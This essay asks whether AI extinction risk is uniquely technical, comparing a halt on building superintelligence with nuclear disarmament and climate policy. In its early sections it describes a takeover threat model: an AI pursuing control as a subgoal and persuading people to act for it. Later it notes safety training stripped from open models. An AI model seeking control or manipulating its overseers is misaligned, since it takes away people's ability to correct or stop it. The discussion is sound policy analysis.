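# Not Building Advanced AI as a Political Solution, and What It Does to the Claim That AI Risk Is Uniquely Technical

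## The claim that only AI lacks a known solution, and the reply that it need not be built

Some people who warn that AI could cause human extinction also hold that it differs in kind from other catastrophic risks. They argue that people know what to do about climate change and nuclear weapons but lack the will to do it, whereas nobody knows what to do about AI. A common reply is that AI also has a known remedy, which is not to build the dangerous kind. If the reply is right, AI risk is a political problem in much the same sense as nuclear war, and it looks purely technical only to someone who assumes the technology will be built. The answer affects whether money, talent and political effort should go into research on making very capable AI safe or into agreements not to build it.

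### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

In most versions of the argument, the dangerous kind of AI is superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive fields. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), count economic, scientific and military ability among those fields, so a program that only excels at chess does not qualify. They expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI matches the generality of human thought, because computers that can do a task at all have usually gone on to do it far better than people. In Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Companies openly pursue superintelligence, and Meta says in *The Future is for Everyone* that it aims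 to deliver it to everyone.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they partly have to guess what it will aim at in a new situation. Bensinger and colleagues believe that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Many researchers think the odds are much better than that, but the uniqueness claim depends only on the weaker premise that nobody has a reliable method of alignment.

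Loss of control is an outcome in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (MIT Sloan, 2023) reports one route to it, which Hinton described days after announcing that he was leaving Google. Someone gives a system the ability to set its own subgoals, and the system pursues more control because control is useful for almost any larger goal. It could succeed without operating any machinery itself, because a system much smarter than people could persuade them to do it.

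### Technical and political bottlenecks

A risk has a technical bottleneck when it stays high because nobody knows how to remove it, even with full cooperation. It has a political bottleneck when it stays high because the people who could remove it don't agree to take the known steps. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the danger would go away if every government and company cooperated for as long as necessary. The essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* makes a related distinction between the technical features of the alignment problem and a civilisation's capacity to respond to them.

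Few risks are purely technical or purely political. Even a perfect alignment method would need every developer to use it, as readers argued in the comments on Ben Pace's 2018 post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One wrote that building an AI that is content to stay sealed off from the world and only answer questions achieves little if other people have reasons to let theirs out.

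### The uniqueness claim

Hinton has also given the clearest statement of the claim that AI is different. In a telephone interview in October 2024, just after learning that he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he said everybody knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, and "it's just a question of the political will". He said he wished he had a "simple recipe" for AI, but he had none. Nobel Prize Outreach published the interview as *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He had drawn the same contrast the year before in a Reuters interview, which the South China Morning Post ran as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023).

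Hinton compares AI with climate change and does not mention nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the nearest nuclear comparison on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* they judge nuclear weapons and power plants "dramatically simpler to manage" than smarter-than-human AI, and add that nobody has a good way to evaluate proposed alignment solutions. On another page, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they call the threat "uniquely pressing" for different reasons: investors put money into AI on a scale that nobody spends on superviruses, and AI yields wealth and power right up to a threshold that nobody can locate.

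Even if nobody knows how to align AI, politics may still be able to help. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people most pessimistic about the technical side, think it can. *The Problem*, which they co-wrote, includes as a key point that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe.

Others did lean towards that inference. Pace advised his readers to prefer technical to political solutions for existential risks because he had the impression that humanity has a better record with technical ones, though he admitted that he had nothing strong to back this up. One commenter argued that a direct political solution is probably out of reach, since not even all AI researchers understand the alignment problem. Another replied that people's understanding of a danger can change, and that political effort is one way to change it.

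The fair version of the uniqueness claim is that even if every government and company had perfect goodwill, they would not know how to make superintelligence safe if they set out to build it, whereas they could end the danger from carbon or warheads by steps they already understand. The part about superintelligence is hard to dispute at present. But the comparison is uneven, because it assumes that they try to build superintelligence and doesn't assume that they keep emitting carbon or keep their warheads.

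### The reply, step by step

1. Nuclear war counts as a political problem because a known act would remove the danger: the states that own nuclear weapons could give them up. Nobody demands a harmless way of fighting a nuclear war before granting that a remedy exists.
2. Those states refuse, but their refusal does not make the remedy unknown. It is the reason for calling the problem political.
3. If nobody builds superintelligence, nobody faces a danger from it, and not building it requires no discovery.
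4. By the standard used for nuclear war, then, the danger from superintelligence also has a known remedy. What is missing is agreement to apply it.
5. To reach the opposite verdict one has to hold the development of superintelligence fixed. Hold nuclear arsenals fixed in the same way, and nuclear war becomes a technical problem that nobody knows how to solve.

The remedy in step 3 is abstention, which means not building a technology, either by never starting or by stopping before the dangerous stage. A moratorium is narrower because it is an agreed halt that lasts for a set time or until developers meet some condition.

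What is missing for each risk depends on which question one asks:

| Risk | Missing if the hazard is held fixed | Missing if the hazard is open to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A defence that stops every warhead, or a sure way to prevent any launch | Agreement among the armed states to disarm |
| Climate change | A way to remove carbon as fast as people emit it | Agreement to stop burning carbon, plus removal of some of what has built up |
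| Superintelligence | A reliable method of alignment, and its use by every developer | Agreement among all who could build it to abstain |
| Natural pandemics | Faster detection, vaccines and treatment | The same, since nobody chooses to start one |

The climate row is less clear-cut than Hinton's remark suggests. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on four planet-level dangers, Bess (2022) calls for rapid decarbonisation and also for new technology to remove accumulated carbon dioxide from the air. He treats the nuclear danger as entirely political, lasting as long as nations compete for power and dominance. Natural pandemics are the only hazard in the table that people cannot avoid by choosing not to create it, so they are a better example of a technical bottleneck than AI is.

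Michael Nielsen's essay *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) quotes Hinton as saying that, for anyone who takes the risk seriously, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things". He sets that option aside because he does not believe it will happen. After the Nobel announcement, he told a Canadian newspaper that AI's development is "never going to be stopped" because it will do so much good in fields like health care, and that the real question is whether people can keep it safe. The University of Toronto included the remark in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* (2024).

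That forecast may be sound, but it is about political will. Hinton acknowledges that companies profit from carbon and governments hesitate, yet he still counts "stop burning carbon" as a known remedy and calls it clear. With AI, he treats the same sort of obstacle as ruling out the remedy. The benefits of AI do not explain the difference, since fossil fuels have benefits too.

The reply applies only to superintelligence, so it does not address the harms of AI systems that already exist. It also establishes only that a solution is known, and that solution may be impossible to achieve. Critics dispute whether not building superintelligence counts as a solution.

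### Grace on ambition and resignation

The fullest early treatment of the double-standard charge is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, posted the essay in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It opens with a satirical conversation in which some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, because the matter is important and they are very clever. They give up after a decade and a half. Someone then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI from being built, and they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a lot of people.

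Grace objects to "such different standards of ambition" in technical alignment and politics, though she does not claim that slowing AI down would be easy. People respond to the enormous challenge of technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but they have dismissed political solutions after a smaller look at the obstacles. She finds it far from obvious that coordination is harder than the alternative, which is to design acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and to do so before anyone else designs dangerous ones. She calls the attitude toward politics a "can't do attitude" and compares it to that of a friend who keeps finding reasons to turn down an invitation to the beach. If technical researchers had felt the same way, she writes, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles to alignment in 2005 and given up.

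Grace bases her account of the mood on her own conversations, and she warns that this is only one person's view of a large community. She also uses "slowing down" to mean more than not building AI. It includes cutting general AI funding, shifting effort towards less risky research, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Only the halts match the remedy in the reply, and Grace allows that they might be permanent for some systems.

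Two of Grace's arguments bear directly on whether AI development is fixed. The first is that restraint is ordinary. She lists human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research among valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. The second concerns the idea that AI is an arms race. In her simple model of an arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whichever side ends up with more weapons takes the other's ten units. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. If any building destroys what both sides own, neither side ever gains by building, and Grace calls this game the suicide race. If building brings ruin half the time, each side does best by copying the other. Her payoffs imply that building is better against a restrained opponent only while the chance of ruin is below 45 percent, and against an opponent who builds only while it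 is below 90 percent. Grace says she made up the numbers, so the thresholds mean nothing in themselves. But the model does show that the case for racing depends on how dangerous the technology is, so someone who thinks superintelligence will very probably kill everyone cannot simply assume an arms race.

Grace also quotes the main objection, from Yudkowsky. He argues that suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so if the leading developers all refrain, weaker ones will build advanced AI later. Restraint therefore only delays the disaster unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. Grace replies that even a couple of years could be very valuable, and that regulation or public distaste often slows a technology by much more. Their positions are closer than they look, because Yudkowsky grants that abstention would work if it were complete, and Grace is tentative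 about slowing AI. She guesses that some efforts to slow it in the near term are a good idea, but says she "could go either way".

### Wang on "lazy thinking"

Four years later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar complaint from inside the industry. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that a mathematician at Anthropic had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, but Wang took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He also criticised "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the belief that superintelligence "is inevitable and the only problem to solve is how to do it safely" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). The next day he added in a post that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat,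 *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

Wang, whose job is to build the technology, comes close here to stating the uniqueness claim along with its hidden premise. He evidently rejects inevitability without calling for abstention, since he wants the industry to leave its "default path" and build AI that gives people more agency. He also doubts that humans could keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. Kanchwala (2026), in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, observes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, went much further the same day and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

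### Inevitability and racing

Treating AI development as a given rests on two assumptions. The inevitability assumption is that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides. The racing assumption is that each developer or state does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Hinton combined them in 2023, when he conceded that stopping might be rational but called the idea naive because, in a capitalist system or one in which countries such as the United States and China compete, it was "just inevitable" that someone would develop the technology.

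Advanced AI might be inevitable even without a race, if computing becomes so cheap that some small group eventually builds it out of curiosity. A halt might also be possible despite real pressure to race, if rivals can check on one another and punish whoever breaks the agreement. Hinton himself gave a reason to doubt the racing assumption in that same 2023 talk. If AI takes over, he said, it will be bad for everyone, "so we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it".

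## Whether not building counts as a known solution

People use "known solution" to mean at least three things, and the reply to the uniqueness claim is much stronger for one of them than for the others. A *remedy* is an act that removes the danger if everyone performs it. A *route* is a known way to get everyone to perform it. A *settlement* is an arrangement that keeps everyone performing it for decades, including people who only later gain the means to do otherwise.

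When Hinton says that people know the answer to climate change, he means only that they know a remedy. People who dismiss a halt to AI as unrealistic are usually asking for a route or a settlement. Each side can be right about its own question, but a comparison between AI and nuclear war has to ask the same question about both.

### The arms race as a problem with no technical solution

The phrase "no technical solution" became famous as a verdict on nuclear weapons. Wiesner and York (1964), in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, reviewed the first year of the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, the oceans and space. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been chief scientist at the Pentagon. They observed that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had shrunk. A Soviet attack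 could have killed millions of Americans in the early 1950s, tens of millions later in that decade, and about 100 million by 1964. The Soviet Union's position was similar but worse. Their "considered professional judgment" was that "this dilemma has no technical solution".

Much of Wiesner and York's case rests on arithmetic that favours the attacker. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about 10 percent of the attacking aircraft on each raid, because a bomber that survives only ten trips cannot drop enough explosive to do decisive damage. A country with thermonuclear missiles can aim ten at every important target and needs only one to arrive, so a defence that stops 90 percent fails completely. The defenders also start late, since they can't design a system until they know something about what it has to stop. One example is Nike-Zeus, an American missile for shooting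 down warheads one by one. The United States gave it up after designers on the offensive side responded with decoys and rockets that carry several warheads.

They did think the dilemma had another kind of solution. They hoped for a ban on all nuclear tests, with inspection rules that would build enough trust between the great powers for them to move on to "actual disarmament".

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) drew the same kind of conclusion about population growth, arguing that, like the arms race, it has no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only scientific technique and requires little or no change in people's values. He used noughts and crosses as a simple example of a problem without one. However clever a player is, they can't be sure of winning against an opponent who understands the game, but they can always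 refuse to play.

By Hardin's definition, AI is not the only problem that lacks a technical solution, since he modeled the whole class on the arms race. A defender of the uniqueness claim can answer that Wiesner and York asked what science could do for a country whose rival keeps building, whereas the uniqueness claim is about what people could do if everybody cooperated. That is fair, but the answer to each question is the same for nuclear war and superintelligence. No existing technique will protect a country from either danger if its rival keeps building, but if everybody cooperates, they can scrap the warheads and not build superintelligence.

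### Nuclear abolition and AI abstention side by side

| | Nuclear abolition | AI abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Known: dismantle the warheads and make no more | Known: don't build superintelligence, though nobody can say exactly where the dangerous stage begins |
| Route | Unknown: plans go back decades and the armed states are still armed | Unknown: plans exist, but those who could build it have not all agreed to one |
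| Settlement | Unproven: the knowledge survives, but bomb material stays scarce | Unproven: the knowledge survives, and better methods make building cheaper |

The remedy for AI is less clearly defined than the remedy for nuclear weapons. A government that dismantles a warhead knows what it is giving up, but one that wants to stop short of superintelligence does not know how far it can safely go because, as Yudkowsky and Soares complain, nobody can locate the threshold. It could stop a long way short, but it would then give up useful systems that would have turned out harmless. So people know of a restriction that would be sufficient, but they don't know the least restrictive one that would work.

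Nobody knows how to end the danger from either nuclear weapons or AI. The 1964 plan was sensible, but Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that the remaining warheads could still destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. A proposal for what states might agree to doesn't show how to get them to agree, and the same is true of proposals to halt AI.

A settlement has to work even though people cannot unlearn how to make things. China exploded its first nuclear device in the same month that Wiesner and York's article appeared. The Federation of American Scientists, which reprinted most of the article in its newsletter, concluded that "nuclear secrets do not keep" and that only enforced international agreements could stop the spread. Secrecy has been a weaker barrier than the shortage of material. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that there was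 a very simple way to make a bomb, and Nielsen reports that his remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible home-made designs. They lacked the uranium or plutonium, which the nuclear states still control fairly well.

Advanced chips might serve the same purpose for AI as fissile material does for nuclear weapons, if inspectors can keep track of them. But Yudkowsky warns that algorithms will improve until weaker developers can build advanced AI too. Nuclear weapons pose no closely similar problem, since no improvement in bomb design has made fissile material unnecessary. An agreement not to build advanced AI is therefore probably harder to sustain over many decades than one on nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to be pessimistic about it. But this doesn't justify calling nuclear war a political problem and AI a technical one, because the difficulty in both cases is getting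 people to keep an agreement when some of them would rather not.

### Whether the reply proves too much

If nobody built cars or aircraft, nobody would die in car or air crashes. So if not building something counts as a known solution, as the reply claims, crash deaths have a known solution, and so does every other danger that people create. A critic may fairly object that a standard is useless if all these dangers meet it.

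The objection does limit what the reply can establish, because identifying a remedy of this sort is easy and doesn't show that anyone should adopt it. But it is just as easy for nuclear weapons and carbon as it is for AI. Someone who refuses to count "don't build it" as a solution for AI also has to refuse "scrap it" for nuclear weapons and "stop burning it" for carbon, and the uniqueness claim then loses its contrast between AI and those other risks.

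Abstention can't prevent some dangers, such as natural pandemics. Even when it can, it is usually a silly answer because a better one exists. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in the last 50 years. Crashes are visible and the industry pays for them, so engineers find the fault and fix it.

Not building a technology becomes a serious candidate for a solution when people may not get to learn from a failure. In 1946 physicists checked whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Eight years later the designers of the Castle Bravo test expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The designers were able to correct their mistake,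 but nobody could have corrected a mistake about the atmosphere. Bensinger and colleagues think a failure with superintelligence would be similarly impossible to correct. They argue that many alignment problems don't show up in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". Readers who expect AI to fail gradually and survivably will consider not building it an excessive response, like grounding all aircraft.

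### Whether abstention only postpones the problem

A halt doesn't solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, so if people still want one in fifty years, they may face the same problem then. Some of the firmest advocates of a halt see it as a way to wait. Bensinger and colleagues expect safe methods to be possible in principle and call them a "long-term hope". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition.

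The objection runs together a danger and a research question. An unsolved research question kills nobody. Engineers don't know how to intercept every missile in a nuclear attack, and in a disarmed world they wouldn't need to. In the same way, nobody would need a method of alignment for a superintelligence that nobody builds. Abstention removes the danger for as long as it lasts, so the worry about postponement is really a worry about the settlement. (Disarmament is reversible too. A state that has scrapped its warheads still has people who could build new ones.)

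For those who do see abstention as waiting, much depends on how fast alignment research moves in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it is best to wait late in development, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his more detailed models, researchers make moderate progress on safety until developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a forerunner of superintelligence that can do roughly what people can). Progress then becomes very rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the system itself, and stays fast for about another year before slowing down. On these assumptions, a year's pause just before deployment would improve safety a good deal more than a year's pause today.

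The shape of that curve is a plausible assumption. The policy also requires developers to confine a finished and possibly hostile system while they experiment on it. That will not reassure anyone who shares Bensinger and colleagues' view that people have very little room for error with such a system.

### The benefits that abstention gives up

Bostrom's main argument is about the harm done by waiting. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation.

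His simplest model sets an immediate launch against no launch ever. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. The launch raises average life expectancy if

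(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. A sensible person might also refuse a gamble that raises life expectancy. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models account for this reluctance, as well as for impatience and gradual progress in safety. In these models, the best choice is often to delay, typically by months or a few years. Never launching is best only where the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves next to nothing. Pessimists believe roughly this about today's methods, so his framework conflicts less with their view than the 97 percent figure suggests.

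Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading has some basis, since in several of the paper's models it is better to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But the paper considers only people who are already alive. In a note on the forum version, Bostrom explains that he did not address what timing would minimise existential risk, and that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk.

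People can know of a remedy regardless of what they would have to give up to use it. A stronger form of the benefit objection is that, unlike disarmament, which gives up nothing, not building advanced AI gives up something of enormous value.

As it stands, this is unfair to the nuclear side of the comparison. States with nuclear weapons believe they benefit from having them. Wiesner and York explain that each side's planners must allow for a surprise attack, so they keep a force that could survive one and strike back, and they make sure the other side can see it. A perfect missile defence in one country would be destabilising, because the other could no longer deter an attack. Anyone who thinks this mutual threat has kept the peace between great powers will see its loss as a drawback of disarmament. Wiesner and York also thought nuclear explosions had promising peaceful uses, a smaller loss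 that they judged the world could accept for a time in return for an end to the arms race.

But the benefits of nuclear weapons differ in kind from those of superintelligence. Deterrence protects people from other people, so governments would all have that protection without the weapons if they cooperated fully, but no amount of cooperation will regrow the neurons of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Governments can also give up the bomb and keep the physics behind it, which, as Nielsen notes, gave the world semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology. They couldn't give up superintelligence and keep its cures, because the danger and the cures would come from the same machine.

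Bostrom allows that specialised AI or ordinary medicine could produce treatments for ageing without superintelligence, which would change his calculations. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and face a smaller risk of dying first than they now face over ten years.

### Weapons that exist and machines that do not

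It may seem odd to call not building superintelligence a solution, because the task is never finished. The remedy for nuclear weapons, which already exist, is to dismantle them, and inspectors can watch a government finish dismantling a warhead. Superintelligence does not exist, so the remedy is to keep refraining from building it.

However, the difference mostly favours the reply. A government that disarms has to trust its rivals not to hide a few missiles, and by Wiesner and York's arithmetic a few are enough, since one warhead can wreck a city. No government yet depends on superintelligence for its protection, so none would have to weaken its defences to abstain. A secret AI project could later pose the same problem as a hidden missile, which makes inspection important for AI too, but no party would have a superintelligence to hide at the start.

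AI companies, data centres and investors already exist, and a halt would cost the companies and investors a great deal. People also have no example of the harm to go by, whereas readers in 1964 knew what a single bomb had done to Hiroshima, and Wiesner and York could tell them that a one-megaton bomb was about 50 times more powerful. These obstacles make a halt harder to achieve, but they don't change the remedy. Refraining from building advanced AI is also simpler than dismantling thousands of nuclear weapons.

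### Whether solving alignment would be enough

Even if researchers found a reliable method of alignment, everyone else would still have to worry about what the developers and users of superintelligence intend. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for a virus as infectious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. His precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, which set up chemical and biological weapons programmes in the early 1990s because its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. It killed dozens of people, and it might have killed far more with better advice.

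Developers can train their own systems to refuse such requests, but not systems that other people build or modify. Nielsen expects that unrestricted systems will always be easier to make, because understanding the world is a clear target, while making a system behave well means following a shifting consensus about what it should refuse. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

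Nielsen gives a second example from biology. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model was very bad at producing them. The developers acknowledge that further training might undo this precaution. Gene therapy companies have a legitimate reason to do that training, because they need viruses that can infect people.

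Nielsen compares pursuing safe AI systems to trying to prevent fires by making safe matches. Cities control fire with building codes, better materials and alarms, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on them. He calls this sort of work external alignment, meaning that people make the world outside the system safe, and he counts the nuclear treaties among its greatest successes. He thinks law and policy are a small part of this work and much of the rest is engineering.

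Nielsen also makes the bolder claim in *ASI existential risk* that alignment research has probably made extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and that success helped start the current race. Wiesner and York had noticed something similar in weapons research, where work on missile defence was the best way to get people to invent devices that defeat it. But Nielsen doesn't establish how fast AI would have advanced without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so he hasn't shown that the technique did harm on balance.

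His more modest claim, that alignment is not enough, depends on only three conditions: several parties can build superintelligence, at least one of them builds an unsafe system or has bad aims, and the others can't contain the damage. The third is the most doubtful. If defence keeps pace with attack and most parties have well-behaved systems, those systems might protect people from the rest, and Nielsen admits that the arguments on this point rest partly on toy models. The first condition could also fail, because one organisation with an aligned superintelligence might become so dominant that nobody else could build another. This would be a technical solution that requires no agreement, but Nielsen describes such dominance as totalitarian.

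Apart from that case, a method of alignment would be the same type of remedy as disarmament or abstention. It would remove the danger if everyone adopted it and nobody used it for terrible ends. Adoption would be easier in one respect, since customers want systems that follow instructions and companies already pay for the research. But people would still need a way to get the last few developers to adopt the method, and a settlement to keep them using it.

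### The definitions on which the claim fails and survives

The claim that AI risk is uniquely technical fails if a solution is a known act that would remove the danger if everyone performed it. By that definition, both nuclear war and superintelligence have solutions, namely disarmament and not building it. The claim also fails under a stricter definition that requires a route to that act or a settlement, because nuclear war has neither. It fails under Hardin's definition too, which requires a change in technique alone, because no such change would end the nuclear danger.

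The claim that AI risk is uniquely technical holds, at least in comparison with nuclear war and climate change, if a solution is *a set of known steps that, with everyone's full cooperation, would remove the danger and still give people what they wanted from the dangerous thing*. Governments want nuclear weapons mainly for security against one another, and disarmament would give them that if everyone fully cooperated. People want energy from fossil fuels, and they can get most of it from other sources. They want cures and wealth from superintelligence, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would deliver them safely.

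AI risk is not uniquely technical even under this definition. Tools for designing viruses could produce both gene therapies and pandemics, and Nielsen argues that the two come from the same knowledge, so nobody knows how to have only the therapies. The definition also makes AI a technical problem only for people who insist on having the benefits of superintelligence.

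## Whether a technology that can be built will be built

It hardly matters whether abstention counts as a solution if someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. Hinton thought someone would, because of capitalism and rivalry between states. Other people reach the same conclusion from the history of technology, because inventors seem to eventually build everything that can be built.

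### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the most general version of the claim that what can be built will be built, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that neglect only causes delay. Even if nobody funds a line of research, better instruments and understanding from other fields keep making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. On this view, funding decisions affect the order in which people obtain capabilities, but not which ones they eventually obtain.

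Bostrom conjectures that a technology that can be built will be built, and describes two ways this could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do it, even though the rest of science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left other research alone would be an exception of the second kind, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they need to show. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in any particular way, "or even that it will be used at all".

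The conjecture is about capabilities, and people can often get a capability, such as treating the diseases of old age, in more than one way. This point is weaker for advanced AI, because thinking far better than any human looks like a basic capability in its own right.

Bostrom doesn't explain why anyone would make the final effort. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an explanation in 2015, when he was an academic, and described it ten years later on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He defends a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians and sociologists of technology use the term as a criticism. They study inventions up close and find only people with ideas and interests making decisions. Dafoe thinks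 they are right about individual decisions but miss patterns that appear only over centuries. He compares them to scientists who have seen wind and stones make waves, and so dismiss a colleague's claim that the Moon moves the sea.

Dafoe attributes the long-term patterns to selection. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first eventually has to adopt it too or lose its resources to the second. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

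Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. In his account, the Japanese forgot how to make firearms and lived that way for about 200 years. Then in 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and handed over white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. The regime fell within 15 years, and its successors set out to learn every industrial art the West had. Dafoe's version is probably too simple, since Japanese farmers and local lords kept a good many matchlock guns throughout the period, but his account of how it ended is more reliable.

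This kind of selection requires an outsider that has already adopted the technology. The shoguns ruled only Japan and had no influence over what Perry's country built. If every state that could build superintelligence agreed not to, no such outsider would exist until one of them cheated. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a strong argument against restraint by one country or a few. It also gives reason to expect strain on any wider agreement, but it doesn't show that such an agreement must fail. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but that governments still respond strongly to the fear of falling behind an adversary.

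Dafoe's point about timing is harder to answer. Researchers had some of the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them very useful. Once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and one of them will very likely find the breakthrough. If the same is true of superintelligence, a ban becomes harder to maintain as computing gets cheaper.

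In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and he calls the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

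He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If one company refuses to build it, he says, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies refuses, authoritarian countries will carry on. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given how valuable the technology is and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". He thinks even mild regulation has struggled in the United States because AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year.

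Only the claim about the simple recipe is about the technology itself. The rest concerns what companies and governments will agree to, which could change if somebody devised a way to enforce an agreement. Amodei's proposal fits badly with the claim about the recipe. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which he expects to slow those countries by a few years. That can work only if computation is scarce and governments can control who gets it. He could fairly reply that delaying some countries for a few years is much easier than stopping everyone for good.

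In the same essay, Amodei criticises people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity, calling this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that someone will inevitably build powerful AI can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to build it has less reason to hold back.

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) disputes the belief that AGI will inevitably be built. He had just taken a 12-week course on AI safety, and he noticed that people in some circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and discuss only when it will come and whether anyone can align it. He replies that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law", and that it would be rational to wait until people are confident that building AGI is a good idea. But he thinks an immediate halt to all frontier development is infeasible and not quite warranted yet. He would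 like governments to agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause.

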